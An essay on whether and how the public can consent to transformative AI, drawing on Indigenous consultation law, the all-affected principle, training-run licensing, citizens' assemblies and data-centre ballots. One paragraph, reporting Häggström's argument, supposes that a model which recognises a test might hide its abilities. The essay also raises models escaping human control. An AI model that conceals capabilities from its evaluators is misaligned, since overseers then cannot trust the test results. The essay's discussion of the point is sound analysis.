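The best-known demand for public agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on it on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is narrower than transformative AI because the latter might also come from many weaker systems. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be done safely and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter.

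The signatories do not all give the same reasons. In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a press release from the institute, its executive director Anthony Aguirre complains that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not really a ban, just a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. A perfectly safe superintelligence would resolve Russell's concern but not Aguirre's. The proposal's text is closer to Aguirre's position, since it requires buy-in as well as safety.

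The institute also released a US poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Another 5 percent supported the current course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person can want regulation and also want their country to win the race. The statement doesn't specify how much support counts as "strong" buy-in, or from which public. A ballot or a citizens' assembly might measure support better than a poll, but somebody would still have to decide who could take part.

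In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver would at least ask the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives. But Häggström doesn't think that each of them must say yes.

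He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that informed consent does not transfer well from medicine to projects that affect whole groups. A doctor knows who the patient is, but an engineer often can't identify everyone a project will affect. A patient can also refuse treatment, whereas few large projects would go ahead if everyone affected could refuse them. Hansson thinks any weaker arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson also objects that asking for consent focuses on whether people accept a finished proposal, when they should be helping to develop the alternatives.

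Häggström therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held.

Hansson's objections are weaker against FPIC than against medical consent. FPIC is collective, so a people can agree through its own institutions even if some members object. Consultation law also requires officials to be willing to change the plan, which partly answers his objection about finished proposals. His objection about identifying the group is much harder to answer for AI. Officials can usually find out, at least roughly, who speaks for the Haida, but no comparable body represents humanity as a whole.

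### Refusing while rivals build

A patient with cancer can validly consent to surgery even if the alternative is death. The surgeon did not cause the cancer, and a patient who refuses at least avoids the operation. By contrast, a small country could refuse advanced AI by banning training runs and data centres, but its translators would still lose work to models trained abroad, and the ban would protect nobody if one of those models escaped human control. By refusing, the country would give up many of the benefits and avoid few of the risks, so its agreement would be weak evidence that it wanted the technology.

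AI developers together create the pressure that lets each one compare itself to the surgeon, since each can say that its rivals would go ahead without it. If two mining companies each told a First Nation that the other would dig up the Nation's valley anyway, the resulting agreement would hardly be free. A government could at least stop both companies, but no government can stop every AI developer in the world.

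The more each state could gain by cheating, the harder it would be for states to refuse superintelligence together. Suppose two governments rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. Each gives 8 to a world where neither builds superintelligence, 3 to one where both do, and 1 to one where only its rival does. If they give building it alone a 6, each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so good inspections might be enough. If they give building it alone a 10, each does better by building whatever the other does, and both end up with 3 instead of 8. An agreement would then also need penalties large enough to bring the value of cheating below 8.

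*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a pact and acknowledges its drawbacks. States would give up useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and the pact could create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though the paper argues that this risk is smaller than on the current path. Its case starts from the view, which it says many experts share, that AI has around a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. A government that put the chance at one in 10,000 might reasonably refuse to sign.

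Even some developers seem to think that slowing AI development requires more than one of them to act. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier". In early December he proposed that safety legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If one of the richest developers wants a law that slows everybody, a small state can hardly be expected to resist alone.

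*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a world in which a powerful taboo stops an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from taking any action that affects a person who has not consented to the effect in advance. The system may suggest actions to a human, who is then responsible for them, or act by itself in a contained setting. It may not operate a robot in public or post on social media unsupervised. The taboo would protect a pedestrian from a robot, but not a translator whose employer accepts the system's suggestion to replace her.

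### Which training run comes first

Consent has to come before the act, which for a mine means before anyone starts to dig. The starting point is less obvious for AI, because capability grows through many training runs and a company can use a model internally well before releasing it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, has it help design the next one from February, and offers it to the public in June. A public vote in May would come before the release but after the model had spent three months speeding up work on its successor.

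METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research caused most of the speed-up.

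Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. The review appeared sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If the law had required public consent before the models crossed the threshold, the public might have learned of the deadline only after it had passed.

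A legislature could choose a measurable trigger in advance, for example by requiring consent before AI doubles the speed of a company's research. But even the company may not know when that happens. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

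No one can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own range for how much faster the models were improving was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The trigger should therefore apply once a doubling is plausible, even though a company would sometimes have to stop and ask too early. A company losing its lead would object, but asking too early seems better than asking afterwards.

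Asking about each model separately has another drawback, because small risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance that AI development causes human extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 percent (0.98^35). Voters could approve each release by a wide margin without ever agreeing to the combined risk.

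The *Haida* judges required consultation on the logging licence and not only on each cutting permit, which was a good answer to a similar problem. For AI, that would mean asking the public about the whole programme before the largest training runs begin. But the earlier the public decides, the less anyone can tell it about the systems. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. A technology is easiest to control before its effects are known, and hard to change by the time they are. Consent in stages, which Wabigoon Lake has, eases the dilemma only if someone can still stop at each stage, which is no longer possible once a developer has published a model's weights.

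### What developers don't know and what they withhold

In medicine, informed consent replaced the idea that the doctor knows best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. In research, the Nuremberg Code responded to Nazi experiments by making voluntary consent "absolutely essential". A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation kills one person in 200 because thousands of people have already had it, but there is no such record for transformative AI.

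People can validly consent to something without knowing how it will affect them. The first volunteers to take a new drug can't know what it will do to them, but they can validly agree if the researchers are honest about that. An AI developer could likewise admit that it can't fully predict its system and give its best estimate of the danger. However, a drug trial starts with a few volunteers who can leave, and doctors watch them before giving the drug to anyone else. An AI system that might escape control puts at risk people who never volunteered and have no way to leave.

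Developers test their models to reduce the uncertainty. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that users tend to keep finding new abilities for months after a release. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, in which case the testers are relying on the honesty they are trying to check. He concludes that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless. This goes too far, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability is valuable. But a clean result proves little, and a clean result is what a company would show the public when asking for consent.

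It is worse for informed consent when a company has relevant evidence and does not release it. Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

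The missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, and anyone deciding whether to allow further development would badly want to see it. The public has time to deliberate if a shortage of computing power will soon slow the research, but may have very little if nothing will. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts could have argued for a different reading if the evidence had been published, though that wouldn't have settled the matter. Without it, they have little means of checking METR's judgement.

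On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

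In a letter sent the same day under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee whose job is scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that confidentiality needn't prevent scrutiny, since courts and regulators routinely read trade secrets. Whether confidential scrutiny would be enough for informed consent depends on who is consenting. If Parliament decides for the country, a committee that has read the full report can advise it. If voters decide in a referendum, they need reasons they can examine. A committee member who had seen the evidence could only ask for their trust, as doctors asked of patients when medicine still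 assumed that the doctor knows best.

### Who belongs to the deciding group

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected how to decide who makes up "the people" (*Future People, the All Affected Principle*). The usual answer since then has been the all-affected principle. In its simplest version, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*).

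The philosopher Robert Goodin takes this principle further than most by including everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect. The actual effects can't determine who gets a vote, because they depend on what the voters choose, which in turn depends on who the voters are. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he concludes that this means giving a vote to "virtually everyone everywhere". It is hard to name anyone whom transformative AI could not affect, so this conclusion sounds less absurd for AI than for a decision about a village well.

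In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that neighbours vote together because people who lived close together used to have more frequent, deeper, more varied and more certain dealings with one another than with anyone else. States and companies can now affect distant people just as much, so the same reasoning supports giving foreigners a vote. They might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. Kenyans could then vote on the licensing of American AI companies but not on American schools. Goodin expects resistance, and compares today's voters to the middle classes in 19th-century Britain, who were reluctant to extend the vote to others after winning it themselves.

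A rival principle gives a vote on a law only to the people that law binds. Under this rule, Americans would decide what American developers may do, and Kenyans would have no vote even if the results affected them. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) finds serious difficulties in even the best version of this rule and suggests treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

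In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who votes, but that the logic of democracy itself limits what they may vote on. One plausible limit would stop a majority from handing all later decisions to an AI system, because no later vote would matter.

People also disagree about whether every vote should count equally. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives people more votes the more a decision affects them. They also consider giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. A translator could then use most of her votes on AI, while a retired farmer kept his for water policy. A risk of extinction threatens everyone about equally, which favours equal votes, but the effects on jobs and profits vary from person to person. Giving more votes to those more affected also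 requires someone to predict who will lose, and nobody can do this reliably for transformative AI.

People who will be born in 2080 can't vote today. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. If this is right, informed consent probably gives no reason to restrict AI on behalf of future people either. Their interests still matter, but people alive now have to weigh them on other grounds, such as the duty not to cause harm.

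A vote of states would be the easiest to organise, because governments already meet and sign treaties. But Canada's vote at a conference would not mean that the Haida had consented. New Zealand's government signed a trade agreement without understanding how the agreement's rules on software would affect Māori, and a global agreement on AI could easily repeat that mistake with thousands of peoples.

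### One refusal among 200

Suppose the world did agree on 200 groups, each of which could stop transformative AI by refusing. If each has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

If 200 groups decided independently and each was 99 percent likely to accept a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 13 percent. With 600 groups, roughly the number of First Nations in Canada, the chance would fall to about a quarter of 1 percent. For 200 groups to have an even chance of unanimity, each would have to be about 99.65 percent likely to agree.

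Real groups do not decide independently. If all 200 relied on the same adviser and always answered alike, the chance of unanimity would be 99 percent, but the 200 answers would be worth no more than one. Bargaining could lower the chance of unanimity, because the last group to answer knows that everyone is waiting and can demand a great deal for its agreement, even if it has no objection to the technology.

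If 190 of the 200 groups had to agree, rather than all of them, the chance of approval would rise more than sevenfold, to over 99.99 percent. With 600 groups, allowing ten refusals would turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. But up to ten groups could then refuse and be bound anyway. If those ten were small peoples whose languages or livelihoods the technology threatened most, the majority would be doing to them what Indigenous consent rights are supposed to prevent.

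If a proposal is bad, the low chance of unanimous consent is no argument against requiring it. The one group that refuses may have noticed a flaw that the other 199 missed. But a refusal also affects other people. Someone with a disease that AI might cure could object that a distant group had delayed AI without her consent. Aaronson is willing to accept some risk of extinction for a similar reason, because he thinks a world without advanced AI is also dangerous.

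The usual reply is that people need permission to impose a new risk but not to decline one. This reply is stronger because humanity can reverse a delay but not its own extinction. It is persuasive when the risk is large, though a delay is also irreversible for a patient who dies during it. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and people who put it at 0.01 percent will probably not agree on who needs whose consent, because they disagree about which choice is more dangerous.

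The same arithmetic applies to keeping secrets as to voting. If each of the 200 groups sent one expert to read the evidence Anthropic redacted, and each expert had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 percent. A company worried about its rivals would have some reason to object.

One people's refusal can more safely be binding when AI's effects on them can be separated from its effects on everyone else. A people can keep its recordings out of a training set, or refuse to let a model score its families, and everyone else can still use AI. Even the strongest reading of FPIC, as a right to refuse, fits these cases fairly well, but it fits superintelligence badly because one group's choice would decide the matter for everyone.

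### Whether the public can borrow an Indigenous right

Indigenous rights law gives a reason to doubt that the public can claim anything like FPIC. The Crown had to consult the Haida because they had their own society on Haida Gwaii before the Crown asserted sovereignty there, and the Mikisew Cree because a treaty promises them hunting and fishing rights. A shop assistant in Toronto has no such history with the Crown, and she can already vote for the Parliament that would regulate AI. On this objection, calling her a rights-holder confuses a citizen's interest in good policy with a people's authority over its own affairs.

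Supporters of public consent can reply that their argument doesn't depend on having the same right as Indigenous peoples. A patient may refuse surgery because it would be done to her own body. For a similar reason, someone whose life a company puts at risk has a claim to be asked, regardless of treaties or who lived on the land first. That seems right, but it justifies only early notice, honest disclosure and some say in the outcome, which is less than FPIC. The claim does not make the public of Toronto a separate government with which Canada has to negotiate, and Häggström's elections would probably satisfy this claim.

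A more practical objection is that extending consent rights to everyone could weaken them for the peoples who hold them now. In a vote of all eight billion people, a First Nation of 500 would cast one in every 16 million votes. Under section 35, it deals with the Crown directly, whatever its size. Officials might also start to treat one large public consultation as consultation with everyone. Canada's AI strategy already listed "Indigenous partners" alongside industry and the public. In Cameroon, a forest scheme that grouped Indigenous peoples with their neighbours left the neighbours in charge.

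Governments could keep public consent separate from Indigenous consultation. A law on public consent could state that it takes nothing away from Indigenous rights, much as the Assembly of First Nations asked of Canada's privacy and AI bill, and could require governments to finish consulting Indigenous peoples before any general vote. These provisions would protect Indigenous rights better in law than in practice, because a ministry with 20 staff and two consultations to run will be tempted to assign most of its staff to the one that more voters notice.

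A general right to be consulted about dangerous technology might help some peoples, such as herders whose government denies that they are Indigenous and who may therefore have no recognised right to be consulted. A First Nation with a treaty would gain much less from a general right and has more to lose. Even if a majority of the world approved transformative AI, Canada would still have to consult the nations whose rivers would cool the data centres, and it could not treat the vote as their answer.

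## Parts of the doctrine that AI regulation could adopt

Much of what Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples requires does not depend on their having the power to refuse, so AI regulation could adopt it even though nobody can get the whole world's consent to transformative AI. A legislature could give the general public early consultation, with more consultation where the possible harm is greater, as well as money to take part, written answers to objections and a right to go to court. South Africa has given its public several of these protections.

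### Where the public already has a right to be heard

South Africa's constitution requires Parliament to "facilitate public involvement" in lawmaking. In 2005 Doctors for Life, a medical group that opposes abortion, complained that Parliament's second chamber had passed four health laws without properly hearing the public. Ngcobo (2006), in *Doctors for Life International versus The Speaker of the National Assembly*, held for a majority of the Constitutional Court that people must get a reasonable opportunity to be heard and that Parliament must help them use it, for example by explaining a bill on the radio or at regional workshops. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a law's importance and its impact on the public. This resembles Canada's sliding scale, except that South African courts have no claim to land to weigh.

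The court struck down two of the laws, on abortion and traditional healers, but suspended its order for 18 months so that Parliament could pass them again properly. It dismissed the challenge to a law on dental technicians, which had attracted hardly any public interest. The fourth challenge failed because Doctors for Life had sued before the bill became law. Ngcobo also limited such cases to applicants who had tried to be heard, been refused, and gone to court promptly.

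The judges still enforce this duty strictly. On 17 September 2026 they unanimously struck down an entire 2024 law on government purchasing. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), about 112 organisations and individuals had commented on the bill, but the Treasury had drafted replies to only 25 of them when it first reported to Parliament. It also presented a new chapter on preferences for certain bidders, which people at that meeting had four hours to read before speaking for two minutes each. Parliament argued that the public could comment later on the detailed regulations, but the judges held that this could not replace a hearing on the law itself. Under their rule, Canada's government probably could not have rewritten AIDA's definition of high-risk AI without hearing the public again.

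American courts had found no similar duty when Czapanskiy and Manjoo (2008) compared the two countries. Much of Europe has a narrower duty under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, in which each party guarantees access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice in environmental matters (FCDO, 2005). Before a government licenses a large power station, for instance, it must consult the public while all options are open, take due account of the result and publish its reasons. Members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision in court.

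The duty weakens as decisions become more general. For regulations, Article 8 of the *Aarhus Convention* only requires governments to "strive to promote effective public participation". The treaty could therefore give people a say over a gas plant that powers an AI data centre, but would not cover the danger that a model trained there might help someone make a weapon.

European data law requires less. Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", without compromising commercial interests or security. A bank could decide that asking customers about its credit model would reveal a trade secret, and a regulator might never learn of that decision.

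Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe whom it may harm, how, and what they will do about it. They must send the results to a regulator, but the article does not require them to consult anyone, so a welfare agency in Finland could list Sámi families as an affected group without speaking to any of them.

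The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments kept the rights assessment, but under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an organisation may refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it into the rights assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, warns that some organisations may claim the data protection assessment covers everything. Relying on that assessment alone would miss harm from a system that uses no personal data, such as a model used to decide which villages get a clinic.

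The amendments also delayed the duty. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the obligations for systems such as those used in hiring and welfare from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities are among the main bodies that must do the assessment, but EDRi says they have until August 2030 to comply for some systems.

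### Licensing one training run

Suppose a country requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and a company wants to run 500,000 chips for 120 days. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would take about 5 × 10²⁷. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.9 billion. The licensing law might set this timetable:

| Week | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The company files its plan before it commits to buying or renting the chips |
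| 2 | The agency publishes the plan, decides how deeply to consult and collects a fee |
| 3–14 | Hearings take place, and independent experts examine the confidential file |
| 18 | The agency publishes its decision and its answers to objections |
| 22 | The deadline for going to court passes |
| 34 | A court must have ruled on any challenge |
| Halfway through training | The company pauses, and outsiders test the model |

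The company has to file early because the agency will find it hard to refuse once the company has spent billions of dollars on chips. The Haida needed consultation on the logging licence for the same reason. The EU's AI Act offers a partial precedent for the trigger. As passed in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission but not to get its permission.

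A developer could avoid the threshold by splitting training into six runs, each just below 10²⁷ operations and each starting from the model the previous run produced. The law would therefore have to count the total computing used across all of a model's runs. The threshold would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years and need no licence. The agency would have to lower the threshold regularly, over the objections of the companies newly covered.

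A regulator deciding how deeply to consult the general public about an AI model would have no Indigenous claim to weigh, so the depth of consultation would depend only on the possible harm. A weather model might need just a published notice and a month for comments. A general-purpose model that might speed up AI research would need hearings and outside experts. The regulator would have to estimate the harm before the model exists, when the company developing it knows the most about it. The regulator could therefore presume that deep consultation is necessary unless the company shows otherwise.

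If the halfway test showed that the model was far more capable than the company had forecast, the agency could reopen the hearings. But the test would miss abilities that appear only after training, when users connect the model to other software or give it longer to work on a problem.

A fee of 0.1 percent of the run's cost would raise $2.9 million. Paying 100 members of the public $200 a day for ten days would use $200,000, leaving $2.7 million for translation and for experts whom the agency chooses. Independent experts might be harder to find than the money, because many people who understand such models work for developers or hope to. The public would also have to trust what these experts say about any trade secrets.

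The written reasons should answer particular arguments. If a virologist objects that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that no outsider has tested the safeguards, the agency should describe the test it ordered, give the result and state what the company must do if the safeguards fail. A general assurance that the agency takes biosecurity seriously would not answer the objection. If 50,000 comments arrived, many of them written by AI, officials could group them by argument and answer each argument once. South Africa's judges seem open to this, since they noted the lack of evidence that officials had dealt with the purchasing comments by theme.

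Under the timetable, the company must wait until the court has ruled, which avoids a repeat of the Fosen case, where the wind turbines were running before the judgment came. But an agency that lost in court could hold better hearings and grant the same licence again, as Canada's cabinet did with the Trans Mountain pipeline. And if the military or a company trained a model in secret, there would be no licence to challenge.

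The training run could also harm people in other countries. The agency could let them comment and require itself to respond, which would take little effort. But people abroad could not vote the government out if it ignored them.

### Citizens' assemblies and developers' experiments

Even a perfect licensing process would leave the decision with the state. Some reformers want randomly chosen citizens to advise on such decisions, or help make them, after hearing from experts and discussing the evidence. In 2004 British Columbia set up an assembly of 160 citizens, including two Indigenous members, to review the province's voting system. The assembly recommended a new system, which 57.7 percent of voters supported in a referendum, just short of the 60 percent required. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters removed the constitutional ban the next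 year.

In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. These cases suggest that ordinary people can handle a complicated subject, and that their influence depends on what the government has to do afterwards. The Irish assembly's work had force because of a binding referendum, while the French assembly had to rely on Macron's promise.

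AI developers have run smaller exercises on how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting rules. The model showed less bias than a comparable one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude models.

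The experiment is good evidence that a developer can turn public views into a working model without making the model less capable, but it is weak evidence of consent. Anthropic chose the question and the participants, and decided what to adopt. Nobody asked the 1,000 participants whether Anthropic should train a more powerful model, and they could not have stopped it from doing so. A licensing agency could put that question to a similar group and publish the answer before deciding on a license.

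### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Voters in some American towns got the power to refuse, which the assemblies lacked. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in 10 states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won all but one. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville and Piqua banned all data centres, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million. The one measure that opponents lost was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

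These results are almost the reverse of the Latin American consultations, in which no community refused. The voters didn't have to negotiate with officials who had already chosen a site, and a simple majority was enough. But the towns weren't a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have organised. In a poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, a large majority but not enough by itself to predict 40 wins out of 41. Some of the measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

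The votes are also weak evidence of what people think of AI models, since a voter who fears a higher electricity bill may still use a chatbot every day. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought over for years.

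A local ban can still make a large run harder. If each of the 500,000 chips in the licensing example needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the company would need 750 megawatts, 30 times the limit in Defiance. It would have to find a town that wanted the project or spread the work over many sites, which it could probably do because most of the country held no such vote.

### Paying when nobody can ask

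Where getting consent is impractical, companies can at least share their profits through a fund. A company that designs drugs may search public databases of genetic sequences from organisms all over the world. It couldn't get consent from every country and people that might have a claim. The parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty therefore created the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Large companies that profit from such data should contribute, but payment is voluntary, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

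The proposed rate for contributions to the Cali Fund is 0.1 percent of turnover or 1 percent of profits. According to Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading*, it applies to companies that meet two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in average profits. A company with a turnover of $1 billion and profits of $200 million would pay $1 million based on turnover or $2 million based on profits. IISD, a research institute, says half the fund's money is for needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. That wording groups Indigenous peoples with local communities, a practice Barume criticises.

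The Cali Fund has received almost nothing. Its *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) records one contribution and one intention to pledge. The contribution was $1,000 from TierraViva AI (2025), a start-up that uses genetic sequences and was too small to meet the thresholds. Of that, $500 is the share for Indigenous peoples and local communities worldwide. Carbon Pulse's *LCAW26* (2026) reported that by June 2026 eight countries and the EU were looking for ways to raise more money. The treaty's parties had not yet settled how to divide the money, and were due to confirm or reopen the rates in October.

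A similar fund for AI training data would have to be compulsory, perhaps as a condition of the training licence. Even then the sums would be modest. An AI company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $50 million at the Cali rate. If the half meant for Indigenous peoples were divided equally among the world's roughly 476 million Indigenous people, each would get about five cents. The money would do more good as grants for archives and language projects like Te Hiku's. A fund seems fair only for material whose source nobody can trace. A developer that knows which people a sacred story belongs to can ask them, and paying into a global fund would not excuse it from doing so.

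### Delay, organised groups and developers who leave

Consulting the public takes time, but losing a law in court can waste far more. South Africa's president signed the purchasing law in July 2024, and it was void 26 months later. *Presidency statement on National Health Insurance Act (NHI) litigation* announced that he would not bring any part of that Act, another major law, into force until the court had ruled on similar complaints.

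Much of this delay came from Parliament rushing the purchasing law. Its own guidelines called for five weeks' notice before hearings, and it gave about three. Two more weeks and a second round of comments would have taken far less time than passing the law again. The 34 weeks in the licensing example are harder to defend, because a rival abroad might use them to catch up. The company could prepare data and run smaller experiments while it waited, which would reduce the loss but not remove it.

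Another worry is that organised groups would capture the process. Industry can afford to attend every meeting. EDRi complains that before proposing the 2026 amendments, the European Commission relied heavily on discussions with companies and held no proper public-interest consultation. Campaigners can use procedure too, as Doctors for Life did. Its case led Parliament to hold new public hearings, but the group did not get the result it wanted on abortion. By early 2008 Parliament had again passed both of the laws that the court had struck down.

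Random selection makes it harder for either side to fill the panel with its own people, and a public fund helps people without lobbyists. The choice of experts who brief the citizens could still bias the panel. An agency could let supporters and opponents each choose some of the experts, and it could publish everything the experts tell the panel.

Developers might also train their models in another country. A state can apply its rules to every model sold within its borders, wherever the training took place, as the EU's AI Act does. This works best for states with large markets. A developer that earns 25 percent of its revenue in a country will probably comply, but one that earns 2 percent there may stop selling. Even a state with a large market cannot count on compliance, since Meta withheld a new model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

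Companies would find it harder to avoid licensing rules if twenty countries adopted the same ones. These countries could accept one another's hearings, so that a company only had to go through the process once. People in the other nineteen countries would then depend on a foreign agency to answer their objections.
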